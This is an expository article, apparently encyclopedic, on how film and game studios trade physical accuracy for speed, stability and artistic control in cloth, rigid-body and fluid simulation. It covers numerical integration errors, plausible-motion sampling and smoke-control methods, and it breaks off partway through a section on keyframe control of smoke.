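# Art-directed versus physically accurate simulation in computer graphics and film

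## What simulation does in animation and film

A physical simulation is a program that computes how things move from the laws of physics. Engineers use simulations to find out how bridges, aircraft and cars will behave. Film studios and game developers use much of the same mathematics to make cloth, hair, water, smoke and rubble move without an artist having to place every fold and splash. Film-makers, by contrast with engineers, have already decided what happens (the ship sinks, the cape swings out as the villain turns) and run the simulation to make it look real.

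O'Brien and Hodgins (2000) wrote in *Animating fracture* that engineering needs accurate prediction, but simulation helps an animator to "realize a preconceived behavior", so numerical accuracy matters less than appearance, ease of use and computing time. Stephan Trojansky, who supervised visual effects on the film *300*, made a similar distinction in Physics Today's *Animation uses old physics to new effect* (2007). He said that when BMW simulates a crash test, it wants the car's real behaviour, for safety, whereas in films, "we want to satisfy the director." Film-makers use the term "art direction" for changing a result to meet a director's or artist's wishes, and they art-direct simulations as freely as sets and costumes.

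### From hand-placed wrinkles to computed cloth

A film shows 24 frames a second, so one minute of animation takes 1,440 pictures. In hand-drawn films, senior animators drew the characters at the important moments and junior animators drew the frames in between. *Physically Based Animation* (Baraff, 2001), an essay from the animation studio Pixar, describes how computers took over the junior animators' work. In keyframing, an animator sets a character's pose at a few frames and the computer fills the gaps with smooth curves. In simulation, the computer calculates the motion from a starting state and a set of physical rules, so nobody has to specify the poses. Rendering is the computation that turns the shapes, materials and lights of a frame into the finished picture.

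Keyframing suits characters because a person can manage the number of controls. A crude human figure needs a couple of dozen, and an expressive one needs hundreds. Even a modest garment has tens of thousands of quantities that can vary independently, too many to keyframe by hand. Baraff shows a single simulated sleeve with more than 14,000 particles, each free to move.

In Pixar's first feature, *Toy Story* (1995), any wrinkle in a character's clothes is there because an animator decided to put it there at that moment, the Pixar researcher Michael Kass told Physics Today. He added that complicated motion done by hand can turn out "awful and very expensive". The studio then made a short film, *Geri's Game*, partly to try out clothing computed from equations, using tools that Kass developed. Simulated clothing reached Pixar's features with *Monsters, Inc.* (2001). *Revamping the Cloth Tailoring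 Pipeline at Pixar* (Waggoner and de Goes, 2022) describes how the studio built a little girl's T-shirt for that film out of flat panels, much as a tailor would. By 2007, according to Kass, garments from commercial pattern-making software moved in Pixar's simulations largely as a tailor would expect.

Animators still create the acting in films, while computers simulate what Baraff calls secondary motion, meaning clothes, fire, liquids, dust and snow. Some of the field's founders in the early 1980s hoped that physics might replace the animator. A program can make a simulated figure walk, but it is much harder to get the walk that a scene calls for, because audiences judge from a walk whether the character is happy, tired, hurt or frightened. Baraff called the early results "inanimate animation".

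### Inside a solver

A solver is the program that advances a simulated scene from one moment to the next. It starts from the state of the scene, which for cloth means the position and velocity of every point in a fine mesh of triangles. In *Art-Directed Costumes at Pixar*, Kutt (2018) describes such a mesh as a large grid of particles connected by springs.

The solver first adds up the forces on each particle. Springs along the edges of the triangles resist stretching, pulling harder the further they stretch. Other forces resist shear (a change in the angles of a triangle) and bending between neighbouring triangles. An artist can adjust these three stiffnesses to make the cloth behave like silk, cotton, wool or leather. The solver also adds gravity and, if the shot needs it, wind.

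Next comes Newton's second law. The total force divided by the particle's mass gives its acceleration, and the solver uses that to move the particle forward by one time step, a short interval of simulated time. If the step has length h, the simplest rule is:

- new position = old position + h × old velocity
- new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

Wilhelms (1988) taught the same sequence in *Dynamics for Computer Graphics* thirty years before Kutt. It consists of setting up the equations of motion, solving them for acceleration, then integrating to get velocity and position.

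With these rules alone, a sleeve would pass straight through an arm, so the solver also looks for collisions of cloth with the body and with itself, and pushes the colliding parts apart. In O'Brien and Hodgins's simulations of breaking objects, two overlapping pieces repel each other with a force proportional to the volume of the overlap. Pixar's solver keeps each garment a small set distance from the next to allow for the thickness of the fabric. The solver also maintains constraints, which are conditions that must hold regardless of the forces, such as keeping a waistband on the waist or a pocket on the shirt. Some constraints lock points of the cloth to the body, while a softer kind, which Pixar's artists call glue, uses a spring to pull the points towards a target.

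The solver then repeats the process from the new state, taking one or more steps for each frame of film. Water and smoke simulations use a similar loop, with equations of fluid flow instead of springs.

The simulated mesh is usually too plain to show. At Pixar, a second, more detailed mesh has the thickness, seams and pockets, and software bends it to follow the simulated one. The renderer computes the picture only after this step.

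Some physics is missing from film simulation. In 2018, Kutt listed static friction between two layers of cloth, which keeps a real jacket on the shoulders, as an unsolved problem. If an animator froze a character in a twisted pose, the pyjama top would slowly slide and untwist, so the artists worked around the problem with glue.

### How correct equations give wrong motion

Even when every force is correct, the motion can be wrong, because the solver treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step when in reality they change continuously. The rule given above is the explicit Euler method, which is the simplest method and fails even for a weight on a frictionless spring.

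Suppose the spring has an angular frequency ω of 10 per second, so that the weight bobs up and down about one and a half times a second. Its energy should stay constant for ever. Write x for the weight's displacement and v for its velocity. The acceleration is −ω²x, and one Euler step gives

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values cancels the cross terms, −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, and leaves the old energy multiplied by 1 + h²ω². Roussel (2019) derives the same factor in *Symplectic integration methods*. This factor is greater than one for any step length, so the spring gains energy at every step with no external source.

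With one step per frame, h is 1/24 of a second, and each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (10/24)², or about 1.17. After 24 steps, the energy has grown about 47-fold and the weight swings nearly seven times as far as it did at the start. Taking ten times as many steps reduces the energy gain to about 52 per cent per second, and taking a hundred times as many reduces it to about 4 per cent. Witkin and Baraff (1997) explain the growth geometrically in *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling*. A point that should move in a circle instead moves along a straight tangent at each step and lands on a slightly larger circle, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it.

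Witkin and Baraff describe a better method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which computes the forces four times per step but makes up for the extra computation by allowing much longer steps. Implicit methods are another improvement, and they use the forces at the end of the step instead of the beginning. For the same spring, the simplest implicit method divides the energy by 1.17 at each step, where the explicit one multiplies it by that amount, so only about a forty-seventh of the energy is left after a second. This is just as inaccurate as a prediction, but an animator can use the shot because it looks like a spring with some friction.

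Errors can also keep growing. If a quantity should decay smoothly at a rate k, Euler's method overshoots zero and alternates between positive and negative when the steps are longer than 1/k. When they are longer than 2/k, each swing is bigger than the last. Stiff materials have high rates, so they need tiny steps, sometimes so tiny that "you never get anyplace" (Baraff and Witkin 1997, *Implicit Methods*). Artists say that a simulation has exploded when its errors grow this way. Kutt shows two that went wrong after a snag, one when a cuff caught on the character's own finger and the other when a dancer's dress caught on her foot. Milder cases jitter, pop or ooze.

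### Why film-makers depart from accuracy

Film-makers and game developers give up accuracy for speed, stability and artistic control. In *A Survey on Position-Based Simulation Methods in Computer Graphics*, Bender, Müller and colleagues (2014) describe the methods they review as "fast, stable and controllable", but generally less accurate than force-based methods.

Position-based dynamics, the main method in that survey, illustrates this trade-off. The solver first predicts where gravity and other external forces will move each particle. It then shifts the predicted points directly until they satisfy the constraints. For example, if two neighbouring points of cloth must stay a fixed distance apart, the solver moves both, and moves the lighter one further. Finally, it calculates each particle's velocity from how far the particle moved. Because the method has no internal springs, it avoids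 the overshooting that makes a simulation explode.

The drawback of position-based dynamics is that the simulated material has no fixed properties. Each constraint has a stiffness s between zero and one, and in the simplest version every pass of the solver leaves a fraction 1 − s of the error. At a stiffness of one half, three passes leave an eighth of the unwanted stretch and ten passes leave about a thousandth, so the same cloth gets stiffer when the solver runs more passes. Bender and colleagues give a correction for the number of passes, but the stiffness still depends on the length of the time step. An engineer testing a parachute could not accept this, but DreamWorks could when it made *How to Train Your Dragon 2*. Steele, Leprevost and Gossart (2018), in *A position-based dynamics system for animated character effects*, report that their solver handled one character's cloth, armour,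 leather and beard together in 0.3 seconds per frame on an artist's desktop machine. This speed matters because artists run a simulation, look at the result, change something and run it again.

Pixar's artists give up some physical accuracy to keep cloth simulations stable. For the skeletons in *Coco*, they fused the arm bones and the rib cage in the hidden body that the clothes collide with, so that fabric could not catch between bones. They also sometimes leave an unnaturally wide gap where a sleeve folds against itself, or tell the solver to ignore collisions between a character's hands and trousers.

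The most inventive departures from physical accuracy come from art direction. Kass told Physics Today that an artist who knows how a simulation should end can run it backwards from there, or can pin the cloth in place. In *Incredibles 2* the designers wanted a very thin character's jacket to flare at the hem, where real cloth would have hung straight down, so the artists tripled the distance between the hem and the layer beneath it. The hero's body stretches as no human body does, so his shirt grows and shrinks during the shot to keep fitting him. *Directing Cloth Draping through Blended UVs* (Olmos Guerra, de Goes and colleagues, 2025) describes a control for *Inside Out 2* and *Elio* that artists can set separately for each part of a garment. At one end of its range the cloth holds the shape the artist modelled, and at the other it drapes like flat fabric. One cape in *Elio* keeps its volume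 at the shoulders and flows freely below.

Art direction can go too far even by the artists' own standards. Pixar's artists tried to give the heroine's pyjamas in *Incredibles 2* the sharp triangular folds of a drawing, which required very stiff cloth. The shapes came out as planned, but the fabric was supposed to be silky and felt unnatural in motion, so the artists softened the folds. Baraff had observed years earlier that matching the artist's world is often harder than matching the real one.

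### Accuracy and plausibility

"Realistic" is too broad to be much use in comparing such cases, so three narrower terms are needed. A simulation is physically accurate if its output matches what would really happen, within a stated error. A motion is physically plausible if physics allows it, given what is unknown about the scene. The graphics researchers Barzel, Hughes and Wood analysed this idea in the 1990s. A motion is visually plausible if it convinces a viewer, whether or not physics allows it.

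A simulation can be meant to predict a real event, to be physically plausible, or only to be visually plausible. O'Brien and Hodgins compared high-speed video of a real bowl falling onto its edge with their simulation of the same fall. The cracks ran in clearly different places, so the simulation failed to predict where this bowl would crack. But both bowls broke first along the edge that hit the ground, then developed vertical cracks, then broke into several large pieces. The simulation is arguably physically plausible, because where a brittle object breaks can depend on microscopic scratches that nobody has measured, though resembling one real bowl is weak evidence. The flared jacket hem in *Incredibles 2* was meant only to be visually plausible.

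Whether a simulation needs physical accuracy or art direction depends on who will rely on it. O'Brien told Physics Today that lawyers also commission animated reconstructions of accidents, and that relying on them could be dangerous because "they can be tweaked however you like."

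## Plausible motion: its definition and how to search for it

People can tweak an accident reconstruction partly because the evidence rarely settles every detail, such as each bump in the road or the exact spin of each wheel. More than one motion therefore fits the known facts. Barzel, Hughes and Wood based an account of animation on this uncertainty in *Plausible Motion Simulation for Computer Graphics Animation* (1996). They argued that an animator seldom needs the one correct motion and can use any motion that might have happened.

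Their thought experiments involve a superball, dice and a baseball, whose motion can depend on details too small to see. After a superball has bounced a few times on an uneven floor, nobody watching can say where it should be. Dice work as random number generators because people can't control them. A difference of a millimetre or two in where the bat meets a baseball changes where the ball goes.

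Real floors have grit, dents and soft spots that a modelled floor lacks. No one measures an object's starting position and speed exactly, and solvers' rules for friction and impact are approximations. Ignoring these unknown details can make a simulation look worse. Chenney and Forsyth (2000), in *Sampling Plausible Solutions to Multi-body Constraint Problems*, point out that a perfectly round ball falling straight down onto a perfectly flat table moves strangely, and that slightly disturbing each collision may help. They add that a driver who trains on simulated bumpy roads will be better prepared for real ones.

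### A cone of possible paths

Because some things about a scene are unknown, a ball might take many different paths from the same starting point. These paths fan out in a cone, which widens with each collision.

Billiard balls show how quickly this happens. They are about 57 millimetres across, and without friction a struck ball leaves along the line joining the two centres at impact. If the cue ball arrives one millimetre off centre, that line turns by about one degree. A metre further on, the struck ball is 17 or 18 millimetres off course. If it then hits a third ball, the third ball's direction changes by about 18 degrees, and after another metre that ball is some 30 centimetres off, enough to miss a fourth ball. Each collision therefore makes the outcome harder to forecast and gives an animator a wider cone of paths to choose from. Every path in the cone is physically plausible, and some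 may end where the director wants.

Barzel, Hughes and Wood distinguished physical plausibility from visual plausibility because real physics can look wrong. A real coin occasionally lands on its edge, but most viewers who saw this in a film would suspect a trick. A simulation meant to convince viewers may therefore need to be physically inaccurate.

Viewers also judge sequences of events. In another of the 1996 examples, a ball bounces across gravel. Viewers accept any single odd bounce, because gravel can cause one, but seven odd bounces in the same direction look rigged. None of the later search methods fully solves this problem.

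A suitable path can be hard to find even when we know it exists. For billiards in two dimensions, Barzel, Hughes and Wood let the direction of the cushion vary a little at each hit and searched backwards from where the balls had to end up. Twigg and James (2007), in *Many-Worlds Browsing for Control of Multibody Dynamics*, doubted that this search would scale far beyond two-dimensional billiards. Friction makes it even harder to run a simulation backwards. A book that has slid to a stop on a table looks the same whether it started fast or slowly, so its final state does not determine its past. Twigg and James (2008), in *Backward steps in rigid body simulation*, addressed this problem with solvers that step backwards in time by sampling possible pasts.

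### Sampling animations by probability

Chenney and Forsyth thought it perverse to look for a single answer when many exist. In their method, the user supplies a simulator, a list of what may vary and by how much, and a constraint, such as where a ball must land or which bowling pins must fall. The program returns a long series of different animations, favouring those that satisfy the constraint and are likely in the modelled world.

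Chenney and Forsyth also gave plausibility a statistical definition. A model, together with its simulator, is plausible if the important statistics of its animations are "sufficiently close to the real world statistics we care about". For example, someone could test a simulated pool table by filming real balls and comparing how long they roll before stopping. Because the user picks the statistics and decides how close is close enough, the definition can be used for both games and training simulators. But a claim that a model is plausible has little support until somebody makes the comparison, and Chenney and Forsyth left those experiments to future work.

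Their simplest example is a ball bouncing on a table in two dimensions. The table is level on average, but at each bounce the surface may tilt by an angle θ, in degrees. Small tilts are likelier than large ones, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10°. Leaving out a constant, each bounce scores

exp(−½(θ/10)²)

and the program multiplies the scores of all the bounces together. A level bounce scores 1, a 5° tilt about 0.88 and a 10° tilt about 0.61, so an animation with those three tilts scores about 0.54. An animation with two level bounces and a single 30° tilt scores about 0.011, nearly fifty times less.

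The program applies the constraint by multiplying the score by one more factor, exp(−½(d/s)²), where d is the distance from the target to where the ball stops and s is a tenth of the ball's diameter. The factor is 1 if the ball stops on the target, 0.61 if it stops a tenth of a diameter away, and 0.011 if it stops three tenths away.

To draw animations in proportion to their scores, Chenney and Forsyth used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method for sampling from distributions too complicated to sample directly. For the bouncing ball it works like this:

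1. Choose random tilts and run the simulator.
2. Propose a change. For each of the five bounces, toss a coin, and on heads add a random amount between −5° and 5° to the tilt.
3. Run the simulator with the new tilts and compute the new score.
4. If the new score is at least as high as the old one, accept the new animation. If it is lower, accept it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. After a rejection, keep the old animation and count it again.
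5. Go back to step 2.

Only the ratio of two scores matters, which is why the program can ignore the missing constant. (If a change is likelier than its reverse, the ratio needs a correction.)

Suppose the object lands a tenth of a diameter from the target in the current animation and three tenths away in the proposed one, and the tilts in both are equally likely. The ratio is 0.011 divided by 0.61, so the program accepts the worse animation about 2 per cent of the time. Occasionally accepting a worse animation lets the chain leave one solution and find another.

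In the test, the ball fell from a height of 4.5 diameters and had to come to rest one diameter to the side. The chain reached good landings within twenty steps, and most of its thousand samples ended within a tenth of a diameter of the target. If s is too small, the program rejects almost every proposal and the user keeps seeing the same animation. If s is too large, the ball often misses. In this test, any value within a factor of five worked. Changing several tilts at once helped, because their effects on the landing point can cancel. When the program changed only one, it could hardly ever alter the first bounce without sending the ball far off target.

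Tilts are also easier to work with than the initial throw, because a tilt halfway through affects only what comes later, while a small change to the throw has an unpredictable effect after several collisions.

The harder examples used a three-dimensional rigid-body simulator. For ten-pin bowling, the program could vary the ball's size, density and release, and the exact positions of the pins. Each pin that ended up as required multiplied the score by about 12. The program found strikes, shots that leave only the six and seven pins standing, and shots that then knock those two down.

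The sampling method never found a way to knock down the seven and ten pins together. Bowlers do this by spinning the ball so that it slides, then grips the lane and swerves. The simulator's friction model could not reproduce the swerve, so no amount of sampling would have helped. The method preserves all the physics in the solver, including its mistakes.

The method was also slow. *Directing Physics*, a web page of sample animations from the project, gives running times on personal computers of the day. In one example, ten balls fall into a box of 35 bins and spell "HI". A five-hour run of 10,000 iterations produced about 100 good versions. A bigger example, with 30 balls and 105 bins, took seven days. Faster computers have since cut such times, but the method still needs skilled tuning. Chenney and Forsyth designed a separate way of proposing changes for each example, and Twigg and James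 considered this a drawback.

In the dice example, Chenney and Forsyth gave the table a continuous bumpy surface, because if the surface tilted independently at every bounce, the table would seem to change underneath an object bouncing on one spot. The program adjusted the bumps until a die landed in a chosen place with a chosen face up, which took about an hour per die. The finished picture shows six dice on what looks like one table, but the program used a different table for each, so the combined scene is only visually plausible, even though each die's motion is plausible on its own table.

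### Where the ten degrees came from

The ranking of the ball animations depends heavily on the 10° standard deviation, which nobody measured. O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, objected that it was "arbitrarily selected" and that perception had played no part in the choice. The first objection is fair, since Chenney and Forsyth introduced the number with the word "say" and remarked that one could measure a real table instead.

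The choice of standard deviation can make the same bounce practically impossible or fairly ordinary. A 30° tilt scores about 0.000000015 with a standard deviation of 5° and about 0.32 with one of 20°.

O'Sullivan and colleagues proposed basing the standard deviation on viewers' judgments. They measured acceptance thresholds for colliding objects, defined as the size of distortion that an observer judges natural half of the time. They then divided the threshold by the square root of ln 4, or about 1.18, so that the bell curve equals one half at the threshold. By the same formula, using a standard deviation of 10° means assuming that viewers accept a tilt of 11.8° half of the time, and Chenney and Forsyth gave no evidence for that assumption.

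Whether perceptual data would be an improvement depends on the use. A game could rely on perceptual thresholds, which would probably widen the range of acceptable animations. A simulator for training pool players should use measurements of real tables, because players may learn the wrong shots from bounces that only look right.

Even with a well-chosen curve, someone must decide how to combine the scores of several collisions. O'Sullivan and colleagues steered pairs of balls towards marked spots and scored two such scenes with their own curves. For errors of angle, the scenes had almost equal average scores, at 0.89 and 0.88, but the second scored far higher when measured by the product of its scores (0.17 against 0.01) or by its worst collision (0.35 against 0.02). The comparison doesn't settle which measure is right, because it included no viewers' ratings of the two scenes.

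The product rule also fits the gravel example poorly. On the 1996 account, viewers forgive one odd bounce but become suspicious when seven go the same way. Yet an animation with seven bounces scores about 0.030 if all seven surfaces tilt by 10°, and about 0.011 if six are level and one tilts by 30°, so the rule ranks the seven tilts as better. Because the formula squares each angle, the score is also the same whether the tilts all lean one way or alternate from side to side.

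A constraint can make this worse. If the ball needs a total deflection of 30°, three tilts of 10° in the same direction score about 0.22, twenty times as much as a single tilt of 30°. The sampler will therefore tend to spread the deflection over several bounces. Chenney and Forsyth found that the ball usually took an early bounce towards the target and kept going that way, which they thought was about what one would expect. They were probably right for five bounces and modest tilts, but that expectation would be less reliable for a long chain of collisions and a distant target.

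### Dragging an object along its path

An animator who dislikes the result of a long sampling run has to change the constraints and start again. In *Interactive Manipulation of Rigid Body Simulations*, Popović, Seitz and colleagues (2000) considered immediate feedback essential when appearance is the main concern. Their program displays the whole path of every object. The animator drags an object at any point on its path, and the program calculates how to change the physical parameters to move the path that way. It then simulates the scene again and redraws it, about 20 times a second in one example.

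The calculation uses derivatives, which measure how much the result changes for a small change in each parameter. If a ball rolls off a table and lands half a second later, each extra metre per second of speed moves the landing point half a metre farther, so moving it 10 centimetres farther takes an extra 0.2 metres per second. When there are collisions, the program splits the motion into flights and impacts, finds the derivatives of each and combines them with the chain rule. It then changes the parameters slightly in the direction the derivatives indicate and recomputes the derivatives, because they change as the path changes.

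Many different parameter changes can usually produce the same movement. The program picks the smallest change, and the animator can set which parameters it favours. Besides the starting position, velocity and spin, the program can alter the tilt and bounciness of a surface at each impact, keeping both as close as possible to those of the real surface.

Between collisions, objects obey the ordinary laws of motion. This is an advantage over control forces, which are invented to push a simulation towards a desired result. Popović, Seitz and Erdmann observed in *Motion Sketching for Control of Rigid-Body Simulations* (2003) that a rigid body under such forces moves as if it had an engine attached.

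Each example from 2000 took two to ten minutes to edit. In one, two eggs collide in the air and land in separate buckets. In another, the animator wants a falling mug to stay upright without changing how it starts. The animator straightens the mug at its fourth bounce, and the program makes this possible by tilting the floor slightly at the third. The mug still tips over because it is spinning, so the animator also sets its spin to zero after the fourth bounce. Popović and colleagues say the altered tilts look like texture in the floor.

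Derivatives work only while small changes have small effects, and collisions often break that condition. Simulators usually represent curved objects with flat facets, so the direction of the bounce jumps when a drag moves the point of impact from one facet to the next. The program then tries random changes near the one it had predicted and keeps the best one. The animator sees a short lag and a "pop" in the motion. If none works, the animator can't drag the object any further in that direction.

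Popović and colleagues listed other limits. The program will not find a shot off the backboard on its own, so the animator has to lead the basketball there. The simulator's method for computing forces between resting objects has no simple derivative. An animator would also struggle to find the sequence of collisions that sends every billiard ball into a pocket. In their 2003 paper, Popović, Seitz and Erdmann added that dragging is a poor way to build many animations from scratch, since every intermediate edit must be physically possible. In their alternative, the animator roughly acted out the motion, for instance by moving a real pencil with a sensor attached, and the program then computed the simulation that best matched the performance.

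Both programs leave much of the judgement about plausibility to the animator. Popović, Seitz and Erdmann knew of no perceptual study of how far surfaces and bounciness could vary, so they let the animator set the limits. O'Sullivan and colleagues cautioned that, with the dragging program, an animator's judgement may not guarantee a result that convinces a wide range of viewers.

The mathematical difficulty remains. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) survey simulators that compute derivatives and warn that even an exact derivative can fail to guide a search. One reason is contact, where the outcome does not change smoothly with the parameters. They also review evidence that methods without derivatives, which run the simulator and compare results, can do better in difficult cases.

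### Choosing among many runs

Twigg and James searched without derivatives. Game solvers had become very fast by 2007, so the two computed hundreds of versions of a scene on a cluster of 24 machines and built tools for finding the good ones. They modeled the tools on a search engine, with queries that narrow the results and measures that rank those that remain.

The versions differ because, after each significant impact, the program adds a random nudge to an object's velocity of up to a tenth of the change the impact caused. Twigg and James chose this limit to stay well within the acceptance thresholds that O'Sullivan and colleagues had measured in viewers, whereas the 10° figure was not based on viewer data. The program leaves gravity and the rules of contact unchanged, but it draws a separate nudge for each object, so two colliding blocks no longer exchange exactly equal amounts of momentum.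 Viewers should not notice the error.

The user narrows the choice by drawing boxes on the screen. One kind of box keeps only the runs in which a chosen object passes through it, and the other kind removes those runs. The program can then sort the remaining runs, for example by how much the objects spin, how often they collide or how soon they come to rest.

To get an unlikely result, users need what Twigg and James call refinement. The user picks a run that is mostly right, marks the point where one object goes wrong, and asks for new versions of its motion from then on. The other objects keep their recorded motion unless the change affects them. If the object now hits something it used to miss, or misses something it used to hit, the program has to simulate that other object again too.

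In their main example, eight letters fall through a board of pegs and must land so that they spell "SIGGRAPH", the field's main conference. Twigg and James put the chance of this in a single random run at around one in a hundred billion, or roughly one in 24 for each letter. If the letters never touched one another, a user could fix them in turn, with about 24 attempts for each and fewer than 200 in all. The letters do collide, so the user had to backtrack several times, but the work took only about an hour. Another example, in which a figure falls down a three-level spiral staircase without going over the side, took 25 minutes and 18 refinements. The user could also discard runs in which the figure just slid down on its tailbone. A fully automatic search might well have returned one of those, because nobody would have thought to rule them out beforehand.

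The method works poorly when single runs are slow. For a catapult demolishing a tower of 192 blocks, 1,549 runs took 14 hours, or about half a minute each. At that speed the user could browse the finished runs but could not refine them interactively. The boxes also test only an object's centre of mass, so a corner can stick into a forbidden region. Nor do they control which way up a letter lands. Twigg and James learned the system quickly but acknowledged that they did not know how intuitive other people would find it.

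They accept a whole animation if each collision in it is plausible by itself. They defend this by saying they know of no evidence that several small disturbances look less likely than one large one. On the gravel example, they argue that independent random nudges will almost never push in the same direction for long. The chance that seven left-or-right nudges all go the same way is one in 64.

That argument works for runs that nobody has selected. A user who keeps only the runs in which a letter drifts to the far left of the board is probably choosing runs in which the nudges were mostly to the left, and the user selects again with each refinement. The odds of one in 64 then no longer apply, and the finished animation may contain the kind of pattern that Barzel, Hughes and Wood warned about. Twigg and James report no test of whether viewers noticed such a pattern.

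## Steering simulated smoke and water

Twigg and James's users could correct falling letters one at a time, but smoke is harder to direct because it has no separate parts to select. A solver stores a velocity in every cell of a grid, and even a modest grid of 100 cells each way holds three million velocity values. Random changes to these values would almost never form a chosen shape, such as a horse. Artists therefore direct fluids mainly by adding forces. Some forces restore swirls that the solver has smoothed away, and others push the fluid where the artist wants it.

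### The equations of fluid flow

Most solvers for smoke and water start from the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations. According to Stam (1999), in *Stable Fluids*, scientists agree that these are a very good model of fluid flow:

- ∇·u = 0
- ∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u − (1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ρ its density and ν its viscosity divided by its density. The symbol ∇ stands for rates of change across space.

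The first equation means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. Real air can be compressed, but it hardly compresses at all when it moves much slower than sound. The second equation is Newton's second law for a fluid. Its left side is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point, and the right side has four causes of change:

- **Advection, −(u·∇)u.** Moving fluid carries its own velocity along with it. If the air just upwind is moving faster, the wind here will soon pick up.
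- **Pressure, −(1/ρ)∇p.** Fluid accelerates from high pressure towards low pressure.
- **Viscosity, ν∇²u.** Friction pulls neighbouring parts of the fluid towards the same speed. It is strong in honey and weak in air.
- **Outside forces, f.** These include gravity, the lift on hot gas and anything an artist invents.

*Visual Simulation of Smoke* (Fedkiw, Stam and Jensen, 2001) gives the force term f a downward part proportional to the smoke's density and an upward part proportional to how much hotter the smoke is than the surrounding air. It leaves out viscosity because, on a coarse grid, the solver's own errors smooth the flow more than the viscosity of real air does.

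### A fluid solver that does not explode

Stam's solver repeats four operations at each time step:

1. Add forces. The velocity in each cell changes by the force times the length of the step.
2. Carry the velocity along the flow. For each cell, the solver traces a path backwards through the flow for one time step, to find where the fluid now arriving came from. It copies the velocity from that point. The point usually lies between cell centres, so the solver takes a weighted average of the nearest cells.
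3. Apply viscosity, using an implicit method like the one described earlier for springs.
4. Remove divergence. After the first three operations, some cells take in more fluid than they let out. Calling the velocity at this stage w, the solver finds a quantity q that satisfies ∇²q = ∇·w and replaces w with w − ∇q. The new flow preserves volume. It also swirls more, since fluid that cannot pile up has to go round.

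The solver then carries the smoke's density through the new velocity field, again by tracing backwards.

Stam's solver is stable for time steps of any length, unlike an earlier one by Foster and Metaxas, which was stable only if the fluid crossed less than one cell per step. For smoke moving at 2 metres per second through cells 5 centimetres wide, the earlier solver needed steps shorter than a fortieth of a second, or at least two for each frame of film. With cells 1 centimetre wide, it needed at least nine per frame.

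The method is stable because carrying the velocity along replaces each value with a weighted average of existing values, which can never exceed the largest of them, however long the time step. The implicit viscosity step only smooths the velocity, and removing divergence cannot add kinetic energy. Only the forces can add energy, so errors do not compound as they do in a cloth simulation that becomes unstable.

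In 1999, Stam could simulate smoke on grids of 16 to 30 cells a side fast enough for an animator to push it around with a mouse. *Quantized High-Performance High-Order Moment-Encoded LBM* (2026), which uses a different method, reports about one second per frame for smoke flowing around a racing car on a grid of 160 million cells, about 6,000 times as many as Stam's largest.

### How detail fades

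The averaging that keeps the solver stable also blurs the flow. Take a row of cells that are all empty except one, which holds a value of 1, and let a steady wind carry the contents half a cell to the right at each step. Tracing back half a cell always lands midway between two centres, so each new value is the average of a cell and its left-hand neighbour:

- at the start: 0, 1, 0, 0
- after one step: 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0
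- after two steps: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25

After two steps the spike should have moved one cell and kept its height of 1. It is centred on the correct cell, but its height is only 0.5. After 24 steps, or one second of film at one step per frame, its peak has fallen to 0.16.

The values still add up to 1, so the total amount of smoke is unchanged. But if the values are velocities, the kinetic energy depends on their squares, which add up to 1 at the start, 0.5 after one step and 0.375 after two. This loss, called numerical dissipation, comes from the method rather than the fluid. In less regular flows, the totals can change too. The University of Illinois course text *grid fluids* explains that backward tracing can fail to conserve mass and momentum.

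Shorter steps helped with the spring, but here they increase the blur because the solver averages more often. If the spike crosses one cell in ten steps instead of two, its peak falls to 0.39 instead of 0.5. A finer grid helps, but halving the cell width narrows the blur by only about 30 per cent over the same distance, and in three dimensions it requires eight times as many cells.

Simulated smoke loses its small curls first. Ronald Fedkiw told Computer Graphics World (2001) that a fast solver without small-scale detail gives smoke that "looks blobby or syrupy". Stam acknowledged that real flows keep moving for longer than his simulated ones and that his solver would be too inaccurate for most engineering. He thought this mattered less to an animator, who can keep the flow going by adding forces. He also suspected that a flow with no damping might be too chaotic to control.

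### Putting the swirl back

Fedkiw, Stam and Jensen's remedy was vorticity confinement, a force that speeds up the vortices already in the simulation. Vorticity, written ω = ∇×u, measures how fast and about which axis the fluid is spinning at each point. They compare each bit of it to a small paddle wheel that turns the fluid around it. The solver computes the force in three stages:

1. Find the vorticity ω in every cell.
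2. Find the direction N, of length one, in which the amount of spin increases fastest. Near a vortex, N points towards its centre.
3. Add the force εh(N × ω), where h is the width of a cell and ε is a strength that the artist sets.

The cross product makes the force push around the vortex. At a point to the right of the centre of an anticlockwise vortex, N points left, ω points out of the page, and N × ω points up the page, the direction the fluid there is already moving.

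John Steinhoff had invented the technique about ten years earlier, and engineers used it to simulate the air around helicopters, where a fine enough grid would have taken too much computation. Fedkiw and colleagues added the factor h so that the force shrinks to zero as the cells get smaller and the solution approaches that of the ordinary equations. They describe the force as physically based, which is fair for its location and direction, since the simulated flow determines both. Its strength is not physically based, because the force is not zero on the grids artists use, and they choose ε by how the smoke looks rather than by measuring the lost energy. Setting ε too high can make the solver unstable again.

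Procedural turbulence, a cruder remedy, adds a random field of small swirls to the simulated velocity. The swirls can preserve volume, and their energies can follow the Kolmogorov spectrum, which describes how real turbulence divides its energy between large and small eddies. This makes their statistics physical, although their positions are still random. Fedkiw and colleagues objected that this puts detail in the wrong places, so the smoke can curl as if it were "alive".

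Artists can still use both remedies. *FluidGen* (2026), a paper on generating videos of fluids, lists solver settings drawn at random from set ranges, including turbulence from 0.8 to 2 for fire and confinement from 0 to 3 for explosions. The confinement setting, unlike temperature or pressure, can't be measured in a real explosion.

### Choosing forces by optimisation

Neither remedy gives the smoke a particular shape. In *Keyframe Control of Smoke Simulations*, Treuille, McNamara and colleagues (2003) let the animator supply keyframes, pictures of where the smoke should be at certain moments. A program then searched for "wind" forces that would move the smoke there. Each wind was a gust that was strongest at its centre and gradually weakened further out.

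The program scores a set of forces by running the simulation and computing an objective, which it tries to make as small as possible. In simplified form the objective is

J = Σ (simulated density − target density)² + λ Σ c²

The first sum covers every cell at every keyframe, and the second covers the strengths c of all the winds. The weight λ sets how strongly the program penalizes large forces.

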